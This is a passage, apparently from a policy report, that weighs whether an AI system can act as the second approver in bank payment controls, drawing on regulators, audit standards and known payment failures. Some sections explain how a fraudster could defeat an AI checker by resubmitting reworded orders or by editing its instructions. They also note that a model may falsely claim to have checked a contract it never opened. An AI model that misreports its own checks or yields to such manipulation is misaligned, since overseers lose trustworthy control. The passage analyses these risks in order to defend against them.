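This is probably the supervisory view that most helps the case for an AI checker. A manager can be accountable for a payment process without seeing each payment. The manager would choose the checker, decide which payments it may release, review its mistakes and answer to the board for them. If supervisors' concern is that somebody answers for the outcome, the bank can satisfy it without an employee as the checker.

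But a four-eyes control should also stop wrong payments before they are made, as well as make someone accountable for them. A manager who answers for 50,000 payments a year will not have examined each one, so they would still need evidence that the AI checker catches wrong payments about as well as the colleague it replaces. The officials' view makes it less important for the checker to be a person, but it does not show that any particular AI checker is good enough.

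This view is compatible with the FSB's later emphasis on human approval, though there is some tension between them. A bank could rely on general accountability for routine payments and require an employee's approval for riskier ones. An interest payment of $1.8 million to a familiar account could fall into either group, depending on how the bank defines them.

### Other authorities in Britain, the United States and Asia

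The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, published its expectations for agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* in November 2026. It addresses financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy agentic products in financial services. Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Firms have to identify which of these activities require authorisation.

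The FCA uses "authorisation" here to mean the permission a firm needs to carry on a regulated business, whereas the FSB's draft uses it to mean the approval of a transaction. A technology company whose agent moves its users' savings may need the FCA's authorisation before it launches the product, but that would not determine who must approve a payment inside a bank. The concerns Albu describes are largely about customers, such as whether they keep their usual protections when an agent acts for them.

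The Mills Review, a report for the FCA on the future of AI in retail financial services, is more relevant to the checker's position. According to *Report issued by the Mills Review*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, firms need to decide at what point a person is involved. A person might approve an action beforehand, supervise the work as it happens, or review only the exceptions. The more a firm delegates to a model, the more it depends on that model being reliable. Models can become less reliable over time, produce plausible but wrong answers, and respond differently to similar questions.

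Inconsistent answers are a particular problem in a checker. Suppose a dishonest employee submits an order with a false account number, the AI checker rejects it, and the employee resubmits it with a reworded explanation. If the checker approves one in ten such orders, more or less at random, five attempts give the employee about a 41 percent chance of success. A colleague would remember the first attempt and become suspicious. A&O Shearman notes that firms need controls around the system in which a model operates as well as around the model. A limit on resubmissions would be one such system control. For instance, the payment system could send every later version of a rejected order to a human checker.

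The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees securities brokers in the United States, has described a risk close to the one the FSB had in mind. Mondaq's *FINRA highlights supervisory risks and use cases for agentic AI* reports FINRA's warning that agents may initiate actions without meaningful human validation, or exceed their authority, if firms do not clearly define and enforce boundaries and approval mechanisms. The phrase "human validation" suggests that FINRA expects a person to be involved somewhere, but the warning does not specify who must approve a given transaction. It also concerns brokers, so a bank's loan operations department would take it only as an indication of regulatory thinking.

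US guidance on model risk covers how banks should test and control the models they rely on. The April 2026 version, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not address whether a language model may act as a checker. A bank cannot treat the exclusion as permission, because the general standards of safety and soundness still apply to its controls. The guidance covers a conventional statistical model that scores payments for fraud, but not a language model that reads contracts and releases millions of dollars, even though the language model is harder to test.

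The International Organization of Securities Commissions, the global body for securities regulators, refers to "AI as a judge" in a toolkit it issued in May 2026. In AI development, the term usually means that one model grades another's output against a set of criteria. For example, a bank could give a model 500 of its payment agent's past interest calculations and have it mark the wrong ones. This is testing or monitoring, and it would become approval only if no payment could leave without a passing grade. Because the technology would be nearly the same in both cases, a vendor may be tempted to present support for AI judges as support for AI checkers.

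In its draft, the FSB cites publications from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, and authorities in Japan, Switzerland and Canada. It uses them to show that authorities support the adoption of AI while stressing strong governance, clear accountability and sound risk management, especially for important and risky uses. These principles are too general to settle whether an AI system can serve as the checker. A bank in Singapore could say that an accountable manager governs its AI checker well, and its supervisor could reply that sound risk management requires an employee to approve large payments.

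### What the industry asked for

Before the FSB published its draft, UK Finance (2025), the trade association for British banks, told regulators that expectations about a human in the loop were unclear for agentic AI. It pointed out that the EU's AI Act and data protection law contain provisions on the subject, and that ethical principles also suggest some human oversight. Yet such requirements are arguably fundamentally at odds with agents, which are supposed to act on their own.

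The conflict is less severe for a payment than this suggests. An agent can collect the documents, calculate the interest and prepare the order without help, then wait for an employee to release it. The bank loses some speed at the last step but keeps most of the benefit. Human approval would defeat the purpose of an agent only if the employee had to approve every intermediate step, or if the payment had to go out within seconds. Quarterly interest is not that urgent, because its due date is known months in advance.

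UK Finance also asked regulators, government and industry to clarify how existing liability rules apply when agents make mistakes, and to consider the responsibility of the technology companies. This matters to a bank whose AI checker comes from an outside vendor. If both the maker and the checker miss the higher margin, the pension fund will want the missing $75,000 from its borrower, and the borrower may blame the bank. The bank's contract with the vendor may exclude liability for the checker's verdicts, in which case the bank would be relying on a second party that bears none of the loss.

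Industry comments on the FSB's draft were broadly favourable. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) agreed with much of the draft but wanted the guidance to set principles rather than detailed prescriptions. JPMorganChase wrote that it was strongly aligned with the FSB's approach. It supported limits beyond which agents must refer higher-risk actions to a person, human power to override agents, and clear human accountability. The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) also lists replies from the American Bankers Association and the Association of German Banks.

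JPMorganChase's position would suit a bank that lets agents release routine payments and sends the rest to employees. It is close to what the FSB eventually recommended, and it does not depend on treating an AI as the second party in a four-eyes control. If an agent must refer a $1.8 million payment to a person, the bank does not have to explain why another agent's approval would have been enough.

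The wish for flexible principles is harder to reconcile with the wish for clear expectations. A detailed rule could state that one of the two authorisers must be a natural person, or that an AI may authorise payments up to a stated amount. Banks would then know what was allowed, but some would find the rule too strict for their business, and it might soon be out of date. Under a general principle, each bank can decide which payments an AI checker may release, but it then has to persuade its supervisor that the decision was sound, possibly after a payment has gone wrong.

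## How auditors classify an AI reviewer

A bank that uses an AI checker has to satisfy its supervisor and also its external auditors, who want evidence that the control works. Auditors of listed companies in the United States follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its standard on internal control, *AS 2201*, covers controls over financial reporting, including those that prevent or promptly detect unauthorised payments large enough to materially affect the accounts. The auditor of a large bank would therefore worry much less about interest that was $75,000 short than about a mistaken payment of $120 million. But the way auditors classify controls applies to payments of any size, and it shows what is unusual about an AI checker.

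### Automated controls and manual reviews

An automated control applies a fixed rule. For example, a payment system compares the receiving account on an order with the account on file and blocks the order if they differ. The PCAOB generally expects such a control to carry less risk than one that depends on an individual, provided the bank's general IT controls are effective. General IT controls govern who can use a program, who can change it and how it runs. If a programmer can switch off the account comparison without anyone noticing, the comparison offers little protection.

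A manual review depends on the person who carries it out. The colleague who checks the $1.8 million order has to read the margin clause, look up the company's debt and decide whether the amount is right. An auditor must therefore establish that the review takes place and that this colleague has the authority and competence to do it. The auditor can ask the colleague about the review, watch it, inspect the records or repeat the check on selected payments. The PCAOB ranks these methods in that order, from weakest evidence to strongest, and does not accept asking alone as sufficient.

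An AI checker resembles an automated control in that it is software and the bank needs to control who can change it. But a fixed rule has a lower risk rating because it is not prone to human lapses, whereas a language model can misread a clause much as a tired employee can. The PCAOB's risk factors also include a control's complexity and the significance of the judgements it involves. On those factors, an AI checker that interprets loan contracts looks riskier than a program that compares two account numbers.

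An AI reviewer doesn't fit the manual class well either. The bank can give the software permission to release payments, which is part of authority, but competence is harder to establish. When an employee can explain a margin clause, an auditor has some reason to think the employee can handle a slightly different clause in the next contract. A model's explanation is weaker evidence, because the model may produce a correct explanation of the clause and still apply the wrong margin.

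The 2007 standard refers to the "person" performing a control. As in the older banking texts, that word does not exclude software, and the standard accepts fully automated controls. Auditors must choose which controls to test by whether they address the risk, regardless of label. A small company with too few accounting staff to segregate duties may use alternative controls, which the auditor must then evaluate. A small bank could present an AI checker as an alternative control of this kind, rather than as a second employee.

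### Why one test can be enough for a fixed rule

Suppose a program calculates the interest from the loan system's figures, using the higher margin if the company's debt exceeds the contract's threshold, and blocks any order for a different amount. An auditor submits a correct order and a wrong one on each side of the threshold, and the program handles all four properly. The auditor has also learned something about later orders, because the program will check them using the same steps.

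The following year, the auditor may be able to rely on the earlier result instead of repeating the test, provided the general IT controls remain effective and the program has not changed. The PCAOB calls this approach benchmarking. A report showing when programmers last compiled the program (converted it into a form the computer can run) can help show that it has not changed.

Even an unchanged program depends on its data. The PCAOB gives the example of an interest calculation that relies on a table of rates. If someone enters 3 percent instead of 4, the program will calculate the wrong interest. Auditors also have to repeat the original test from time to time, because a program's circumstances can change. For example, a control designed for positive amounts may stop working when negative amounts begin to appear.

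With a language model, the reasoning fails at an earlier step. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so a checker may catch a particular wrong order only 19 times out of 20 and still have a 95 percent chance of passing a single test with that order. The bank can reduce this variation through the model's settings, but even a model that always gives the same answer to the same order may respond differently when another contract words the margin differently. An auditor can read the interest program to see which cases it treats alike, but nobody can reliably do this with a large language model.

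Vendor updates are a separate problem for benchmarking. The PCAOB considers it especially effective for purchased software when changes are unlikely, for instance because the vendor does not let customers alter the code. A bank cannot alter the code of a model it accesses over the internet, but the vendor can replace the model.

*Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) describes a legal team that uses AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. The paper comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body whose 2013 framework companies use to assess internal control. In the example, a vendor updates the software that turns scanned pages into text, and accuracy falls. Quarterly monitoring reveals the problem, and the team restores the earlier version within 24 hours. This may be soon enough when lawyers confirm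 the tool's findings before acting on them, but an AI checker with a similar fault could release payments for weeks before the quarterly review.

A bank can negotiate a fixed model version or run its own copy. It also has to control the instructions and the document sources, since changing either can change the verdict. These measures help show that the checker is the one the auditor tested, but a single test is still not enough.

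An AI checker that gives inconsistent answers can still be audited, but not with a single test. Auditors already rely on manual reviews, even though an employee may approve on Friday afternoon what they would have questioned on Monday morning. They test a number of payments over a period, and the PCAOB does not require a control to work without any deviation. An auditor could treat an AI checker in the same way. Software is also easier to test than an employee because the bank can give it the same order a thousand times.

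COSO suggests that the definition of a control failure may need to change for generative AI, with acceptable ranges on several measures instead of pass or fail. That could work for honest mistakes, but less well against a dishonest maker who learns which orders the checker approves.

### Tool or reviewer in the professional guidance

The control changes little if AI summarises a contract for an employee who still reviews the payment properly. The accounting firm BDO's *Reviewing AI in Finance Processes* treats such uses as lower risk than those where AI affects payment decisions or accounting entries with limited human oversight. The professional bodies cover the lower-risk uses more fully.

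COSO released guidance on internal controls related to generative AI on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. The guidance is not a formal update to COSO's 2013 framework, as KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* points out, so companies can adapt it to their circumstances.

A useful concept for four-eyes controls is "AI reliance", which means that management depends on the AI's output as part of the evidence that a financial reporting control works. In COSO's example, AI matches accounting entries to supporting documents, and management approves the entries using only the AI's output. If the person responsible for the control repeats the matching for all or a sample of the entries and documents the review, the company is not relying on the AI.

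A person approves the payment in both versions. By this test, an employee who releases the $1.8 million after reading only the AI's findings is relying on the AI, even though the payment record shows a human checker. The employee would not be relying on it if they recalculated the interest from the contract. The auditor may therefore need evidence about the AI even when a person has the power to release the payment. BDO's *Artificial Intelligence* adds that general IT controls become significantly more important when there is such reliance.

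COSO also describes a reconciliation agent that posts an accounting entry without human approval if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and no policy exception applies. It sends everything else to an employee. COSO also suggests comparing outputs from independent models as a control. It therefore accepts that AI can perform part of a control. But it suggests separating AI assistance from authoritative decisions in areas of significant impact, and recommends treating AI outputs as claims that need validation.

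An AI checker's approval is itself an AI output, so if that recommendation meant someone had to validate every approval, the AI would no longer be the final checker. COSO avoids this by matching the amount of human confirmation to the risk, so testing and sampling might be enough for small, routine payments. Its guidance doesn't set a payment size above which a person must approve, and a bank would struggle to use it as proof that software alone may release $1.8 million.

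Financial Executives International, an association of senior finance staff, takes a similar approach in its framework *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* The framework notes that financial controls traditionally assume that a person reviews and a person approves. Because companies may be unable to inspect an AI system's reasoning, the framework concentrates on testing the system's results. This suits an AI checker fairly well, since a bank can check whether it rejected a wrong order without knowing how it reached that decision.

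The UK Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, has been more explicit about AI reviewing AI, but its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers tools that audit firms use in their own work, not the controls of the companies they audit. According to the guidance, one language model can review another's work and may notice errors that the first would miss. Even the same model can provide a meaningful review if it receives different instructions. The system can then accept the work, reject it or refer it to a person, based on the review.

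In one of the FRC's examples, an AI tool selects higher-risk contracts for testing, and no person reviews each of its classifications. This is very close to what an AI checker does, but an audit has other safeguards. Auditors test the selected contracts themselves and may use other procedures to examine the same revenue. The audit loses some of its evidence if the tool overlooks a contract, whereas money leaves the bank if an AI checker overlooks a false account number. In another example, where the tool summarises board minutes, the firm still requires an auditor to read them.

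The PCAOB's standard does not address AI as either a tool or a reviewer. CalCPA, California's professional body for accountants, says older standards still largely govern AI in auditing. Christina Ho, then a PCAOB member, acknowledged in November 2025 that the board had fallen behind on technology. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) quotes her call for clear guidance on how audit firms should use AI responsibly. Such guidance would help auditors with their own tools but would not necessarily cover how to assess a client's AI checker.

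The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) is one of COSO's five sponsoring organisations. In the IIA's magazine, Lamb (2026) presented COSO's guidance as a practical roadmap in *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance*. Sponsorship links the IIA to COSO's treatment of AI as both tool and performer, but the guidance is not an IIA standard that allows AI to give a second approval. ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, is closest to the technical side of the problem. Its members' work on system access and program changes matters whether AI advises the checker or replaces the checker.

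### The dispute over AI as a model validator

Banks face a similar question about validating the models they use to measure risk, such as a model that estimates how many borrowers will default. Before a bank relies on such a model, people who did not build it test whether it is fit for purpose. The Risk.net article *Bot's job?* reports that some quantitative analysts doubt that AI can do this validation, while supervisors cautiously welcome a new generation of model risk management.

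An AI could run a loan-default model on thousands of invented borrowers and compare the model's code with its documentation much faster than a human team. But a validator also has to ask whether the model's assumptions make sense for the bank. If a bank has just started lending to restaurants, for example, a model built on loans to factories may pass every numerical test and still be the wrong one to use. There may be no known correct answers against which to test the AI's judgement on that point.

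Supervisors' cautious welcome of AI in model validation gives only limited support to AI checkers. A risk committee can read an AI's validation report and ask for more work before the bank uses the model, whereas an AI checker's approval takes effect at once. But checking an interest payment is a narrower task and usually has a definite right answer. It is consistent to trust AI to check payments but not to validate a default model, or to accept its help with validation but require a person to release payments.

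The two uses can also overlap. A bank might use one AI system to test its AI checker and then show the auditor the favourable results. The auditor would need to know who chose the test cases and who confirmed the correct answers. Otherwise, the evidence for one AI system would rest on the unverified judgement of another.

### Evidence for the AI's approval of the interest payment

Where a company relies on AI, COSO expects it to document the instructions, settings and model version, explain how it chose samples and show how it resolved exceptions. It also recommends that whoever can configure an AI system should not have authority to approve its outputs. For a four-eyes control, the auditor would also want evidence that the AI checker is separate from the maker. In the running example, the evidence might include the following.

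| Evidence | What it should show for the interest payment |
|---|---|
| Description of the check | The AI must recalculate the interest, confirm that it is due and compare the receiving account with the bank's records |
| Permissions | The AI can release orders but cannot create or edit them, and the maker cannot change its instructions |
| Sources | The AI obtains the contract and account details from the bank's records, not from copies supplied by the maker |
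| Test results | Over repeated attempts, the AI accepts correct orders and rejects those with the wrong margin, a false account or $120 million of principal |
| Change history | The bank knows which model and instructions were in use, who approved each change and whether staff tested it |
| Payment record | The auditor can see the order, the documents the AI opened, its verdict and the time of release |
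| Exceptions | Employees investigated the orders that the AI rejected or referred to them, and recorded what they decided |
| Owner | A named manager is responsible for the checker and can suspend it |

A year without known wrong payments would not replace the test results. The PCAOB does not let auditors infer that a control is effective merely because they found no errors in the accounts. If the maker prepared every order correctly, a checker that approved everything would have the same record as a good one.

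The payment record should include the system's log of which documents the AI opened, as well as the AI's explanation of its verdict, because a language model can claim to have compared the order with the contract without opening the contract. With a good log, an auditor may learn more about an AI's review than about an employee's, since an employee often leaves only a name and a time.

Separate permissions are not enough if the AI checker accepts the maker's work without verifying it. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* warns that an agent may rely on another agent's flawed output because its task does not include validating that output. It also warns that a single automated workflow can combine roles a company used to separate, especially when the agents share a model. An auditor could test whether the checker verifies the maker's work by changing the margin in the maker's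 calculation and seeing whether the checker goes back to the contract or accepts the new figure.

If an outside vendor runs the checker, the bank may be unable to supply all of this evidence itself. Companies often rely on a SOC 1 report, in which an independent auditor examines a service provider's controls relevant to its customers' financial reporting. But KPMG cautions that a standard report may not cover the risks of AI agents. For example, the auditor could confirm that the vendor restricts server access but not check whether it tests new model versions on loan contracts. The bank would then have to run those tests itself before each update, or keep an employee as the checker until it has.

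## What a human checker contributes, and how often human checkers fail

A bank that lacks good evidence about an AI checker can keep an employee in the role, but this is safer only if the employee contributes something the software would not and does the job reasonably well. The case for a human checker rests on four premises.

1. A person knows things that are not in the documents.
2. A person can refuse.
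3. A bank can hold a person responsible.
4. A second person deters fraud, because a dishonest maker would have to persuade them to join in.

The conclusion that an AI system cannot take the person's place follows only if software lacks these qualities and the bank has no other way to supply them. A bank might, for instance, use software to compare the figures and make a manager responsible for the result.

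### Knowledge from outside the documents

The colleague who checks the $1.8 million interest payment may know things that aren't in the contract or the notice. They may remember that the company repaid $20 million of the loan last week, so the principal in the calculation is out of date. They may have heard that the pension fund is changing banks, or noticed that the maker is oddly keen to send this one payment before lunch.

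An AI checker has only its training and whatever the bank connects it to, but that can include a great deal. When checking a payment to a fund, it could search three years of earlier payments, read every amendment to the contract and find last week's repayment in the loan system before a human checker had finished the first document. The software may well be more likely than a person to find a relevant fact that somebody wrote down. A human checker's advantage is knowing facts that nobody recorded and being able to find out more, for instance by telephoning the fund on a number the bank already had. A bank could keep some of that advantage by letting the AI checker hold a doubtful order until an employee has made the call.

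What a human checker contributes also depends on who the person is. A loan officer who has dealt with the company for ten years knows a lot about it. An employee in a processing centre who releases 300 orders a day for clients in 40 countries has little information beyond what is on the screen, so the premise is barely true for that employee.

### The power to refuse

A junior employee checking a $120 million order might give in when the maker's boss calls to say that the client is waiting. An AI checker can reject the order quite easily because it has no career to protect.

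But the premise usually means more than rejecting an order. An employee can object for a reason that no instruction anticipated, keep objecting after a manager tells them to stop, and take the matter to internal audit. A manager who wants a bad payment released must persuade that employee or move them to another job, and either may attract attention. If the checker is an AI system, the manager may only need someone to change its instructions.

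A bank can build some of this resistance into the system. It could lock every rejected order, report each rejection to a department outside the manager's control, and stop anyone in loan operations from overruling the software. The AI's refusal might then be harder to get around than a nervous clerk's, but a person would still have to read the reports and pursue the dispute.

### Responsibility and the UK senior managers regime

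Because a bank cannot dismiss a language model and a regulator cannot fine one, the usual proposal is to name a manager who is accountable for everything the AI approves. The United Kingdom is a good place to test this proposal because its banks already have to name such managers.

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in 2016 in response to problems that emerged in the financial crisis. The Bank of England's *PS12/26* (2026) explains that the regime identifies a firm's most senior decision-makers and makes them accountable for their actions. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, regulators can act against a senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach of the rules.

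The SMCR has never required senior managers to perform every activity personally, as Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* A head of operations can leave payment checks to fifty employees, and on this view could also leave them to software, given effective oversight. In November 2026 the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, found no firm arguing for a different accountability model.

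The head of operations therefore answers for the AI's approvals, but already answered for the payment process when an employee was the checker. Replacing that employee with software removes an accountable checker without adding an accountable manager. The regime's conduct rules also cover ordinary bank staff, who must act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence. An employee who releases orders without opening the contract may personally breach these rules, while the software has no equivalent duty.

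Suppose the AI checker releases $120 million to the pension fund. The head of operations had staff test the software on 2,000 orders and reviewed its mistakes every month, which may well amount to reasonable steps. The maker made an honest mistake. The bank bears any loss, and quite possibly no individual is at fault for the approval. If the checker had been an employee, the bank could have asked whether that person looked at the amount, and knowing that the bank would ask gives an employee a reason to look.

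Whether it is enough to hold a named manager responsible depends on what the responsibility is for. If the aim is to give somebody a strong reason to make the control work, one manager whose career depends on the checker's whole record may do better than fifty clerks who each expect their few mistakes to pass unnoticed. The manager is a poor substitute if somebody must answer for a particular payment, because the manager never saw it. Sheldon Mills, who led the review, describes a change from "approver", who authorises what an AI has prepared, to "observer", who monitors outcomes while the AI acts within agreed limits. Accountability becomes harder to trace as this change happens. Mills also said that the regulatory framework was designed for decisions "made by people, approved by people", as Health & Protection reported.

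It is also unclear how much the manager has to do. The House of Commons Treasury Committee wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026, including on the assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. On 19 October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, including on governance and accountability, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The lawyer David Rundle said the examples reveal little about what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). If Rundle is right, the head of operations still cannot tell whether 2,000 test orders would be enough.

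### Bribery and control of the instructions

An AI checker has no debts, no family to threaten and no use for a share of the money, so a maker who wants to divert the $1.8 million cannot bribe or threaten it as they might a colleague. This is perhaps the best argument for using an AI checker in a department that mainly fears collusion.

Somebody writes the AI checker's instructions and sets its permissions. If an administrator instructs it to accept any receiving account that the maker has marked as verified, the maker can send money anywhere, and the payment record will still show two approvals. The administrator has then gained the power that the second employee used to hold, and possibly more, because a bribed employee can release the orders in one queue, while the new instruction affects every order the software handles.

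If the maker and the AI checker's administrator are different people, the fraud still takes two people, but the accomplice works in the technology department or for the vendor instead of in loan operations. But one person is enough if the maker can edit the checker's instructions or gets the administrator's password. A bank that wants an AI checker to deter fraud therefore needs two people to approve any change to the checker's instructions, permissions or model version. This should add little work, because such changes are far rarer than payments.

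A maker can also try to deceive the checker without an accomplice. People can be deceived too, but recruiting or testing a colleague is risky. If one colleague in twenty would join a fraud, a thief who approaches one at random has a 95 percent chance of being refused, and perhaps reported to the bank. Repeatedly trying to get a fraudulent order past an AI checker carries little such risk unless employees investigate the orders it rejects, in which case the bank still relies on people for part of the deterrence.

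### Two mistakes at Citigroup

All this assumes a human checker who does the job. Citigroup has twice shown what can happen otherwise.

Three people handled the Revlon loan payment of August 2020 before it left the bank. *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), a decision of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, describes how they missed an error. Citigroup wanted to pay interest to Revlon's lenders while rearranging part of the loan. The easiest way to do this in its loan software was to enter a full repayment and direct the principal to an internal account, so that only the interest went out. This required entries in three fields, but the maker, who worked for the outsourcing company Wipro, filled in only one. A second Wipro employee checked the transaction, and a Citigroup manager then approved it, noting incorrectly that the principal was going to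 the internal account.

In fact, the money was going to the lenders. All three people believed that one field was enough, although the bank's manual listed all three fields. The software warned that funds would leave the bank but did not show how much. The warning matched what they expected, since the interest was supposed to leave. Nobody at the bank noticed the mistake until the next day.

The third person added very little protection here because the manager shared the maker's assumption and did not test it. A person or program that compared the total about to leave the bank with the $7.8 million due would have caught the mistake. The asset managers who kept the money argued that they had no reason to believe a sophisticated bank would err so badly, Claims Journal reported.

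In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, an error more than thirty times the bank's total assets. According to ARY News' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025), a Reuters story based on Financial Times reporting, both a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction missed the error. A third employee noticed it 90 minutes after the bank processed the payment, and the bank reversed it several hours later. No money left Citigroup, which said there was no impact on the bank or its client.

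An amount of $81 trillion is obviously wrong, even to someone with no outside knowledge. The second official may not have looked at the amount, or may have looked without taking it in. The employee who did notice saw the error only after the credit was in the account, and so was not acting as a four-eyes checker.

These cases show that human checkers can miss enormous errors, but not how often they do. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) reports that experts say mistakes of this size are extremely rare. The public hears about wrong orders that get through but almost never about those a checker sends back, so nobody can work out a miss rate from the news.

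### One official in two roles at Punjab National Bank

In early 2018, India's Punjab National Bank revealed a fraud of about $1.8 billion. Firstpost's *PNB fraud* (2018), a Reuters report, describes what investigators and bank executives alleged at the time. They said that a deputy manager at a Mumbai branch sent false guarantees through SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment messages, and that other banks relied on these guarantees to lend money to a group of jewellery companies.

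Each message should have involved a maker, a checker and an authoriser, according to a separate Firstpost article. But the official had passwords to both send a message and approve it, and in some cases a junior colleague did both. The Tribune reported that the official told investigators about illegally obtaining a high-level password and sharing it with employees and directors of the client's company. A senior executive at the bank told Reuters that password sharing was not best practice but happened because busy staff look for shortcuts.

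Other safeguards also failed. The bank's accounting system had no link to SWIFT, so staff had to record each guarantee by hand, and the official allegedly did not record the false ones. The official also stayed at the branch from 2010 to 2017, although staff were normally rotated regularly. At least 150 false guarantees went out. In *RBI's statement on fraud in Punjab National Bank*, the Reserve Bank of India blamed delinquent behaviour by one or more employees and a failure of internal controls.

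The junior colleague's uncle said his nephew had just been following superiors' orders. If so, a second person was sometimes present but in practice had very little power to refuse.

An AI checker would not have shared its password to save time, but a person with the authoriser's password could have bypassed it as easily as a colleague. An AI checker depends as much as a human one on the bank controlling who can approve, and the bank had lost that control. The bank's response also dealt with access. The Quint's *PNB Adopts Strict SWIFT Controls After Nirav Modi Fraud Case* reports that the bank allowed only officers to initiate SWIFT messages. An AI checker might have detected guarantees that were missing from the bank's books, but so would an ordinary link between the two systems, which most private banks in India already had.

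### Experiments on people reviewing AI output

An employee who checks the work of an AI system is also exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without examining it enough. Researchers can measure this by deliberately giving people wrong suggestions.

Some of the worst results come from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Even for very experienced readers, the rate fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The readers would have misjudged some of these cases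 without any suggestion.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a rate of automation bias that looks much lower, at about 7 percent. Pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25 percent threshold to the AI's side. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases, but in the other 38 it replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Those 38 cases are about 7 percent of the 560 assessments. Time pressure did not change the rate but made the resulting errors more severe.

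The 7 percent is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it is not a miss rate. If a checker approves 1,000 payment orders, 10 of which are wrong, the wrong approvals make up only 1 percent of the orders, but the miss rate is 100 percent.

Training may make people less likely to adopt a wrong recommendation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US public with West Point cadets. Participants made an identification, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The public switched to a wrong recommendation in 143 cases (9.0 percent) and the cadets in 20 (3.9 percent). The cadets probably differ from the public in other ways too, so training may not explain the whole gap.

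In the pathology and West Point experiments, people made their own judgement before they saw the machine's. An employee who opens an order that an agent has already filled in sees the agent's amount first, and may be easier to mislead. A bank could copy the experiments by hiding that amount until the employee has calculated the interest and entered their own figure.

Software design can also discourage checkers from correcting errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Many payment systems make it easier to approve a faulty payment than to reject it, because approval takes one click while rejection requires a written reason.

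*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in what they were asked to do, such as judge whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that matched their own jobs. This is better news for banks, whose checkers are in that position and also have an incentive to be careful. But the radiologists were experts reading mammograms, and they still did badly. Nearly a third of the suggestions they were shown were wrong, whereas a bank employee who meets one wrong order in a thousand gets much less practice at finding errors and has less reason to expect one.

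People also defer to other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made readers less accurate regardless of the label. An employee who checks a colleague's order can therefore be misled in much the same way, as the Revlon payment suggests. AI systems may have the same weakness. In the 2026 paper's experiment, AI agents that interpret medical images received falsified findings, and how much they deferred depended on where the findings supposedly came from. An AI checker might likewise accept a wrong margin because the order appears to come from a trusted department.

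None of these experiments tested bank staff on payment orders, so they do not show how many wrong payments a bank's checkers approve, but they make it hard to assume that the number is small.

### The standard an AI checker has to meet

If a bank measured its human checkers and found that they approve 20 of every 100 wrong orders, it would be odd to reject an AI checker for approving 10. People who object to AI checkers often assume that a human checker reads every contract and notices everything, but the Citigroup cases are evidence against this.

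These human failures are not evidence that an AI checker is any good. If the software approves 40 of the same 100 orders, it is still worse than the employees. The mammogram experiment measured radiologists, and the Revlon case concerned three people who misunderstood a screen, so we can't infer from either how often a language model misreads a margin clause.

The number of missed orders can also mislead. The employees' 20 might all be interest payments, each $75,000 short, for a total of $1.5 million. The AI's 10 might include one that sends the pension fund $120 million of principal. Before calling the AI the better checker, the bank would have to consider how large the errors were and how easily it could recover the money.

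Even if an AI checker missed very few wrong orders, the bank would still need someone to answer for the approvals and, to guard against fraud, two people to approve changes to the AI's instructions. The bank could also try to improve the human check before replacing it. If employees approve 20 of every 100 wrong orders because each has 300 orders a day to release, the bank could give them fewer orders or make them calculate the interest before they see the maker's figure. If they then approved only 5, an AI checker that missed 10 would no longer be good enough.

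## How shared errors weaken a second check, and how to measure it

Miss rates such as 20 or 10 in every 100 wrong orders are useful only if the bank measured them on the kinds of errors the maker actually makes. If maker and checker tend to go wrong on the same orders, the checker may catch nearly every mistake a tester can think of, yet approve a third of the maker's real ones.

### Two meanings of independence

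Banks usually call two parties independent when they have separate logins, managers or employers. In statistics, two events are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other. For a four-eyes control, pick an order at random. Let M be the event that the maker gets it wrong, and let C be the event that the checker would approve a wrong version of it. Their errors are independent if

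P(M and C) = P(M) × P(C)

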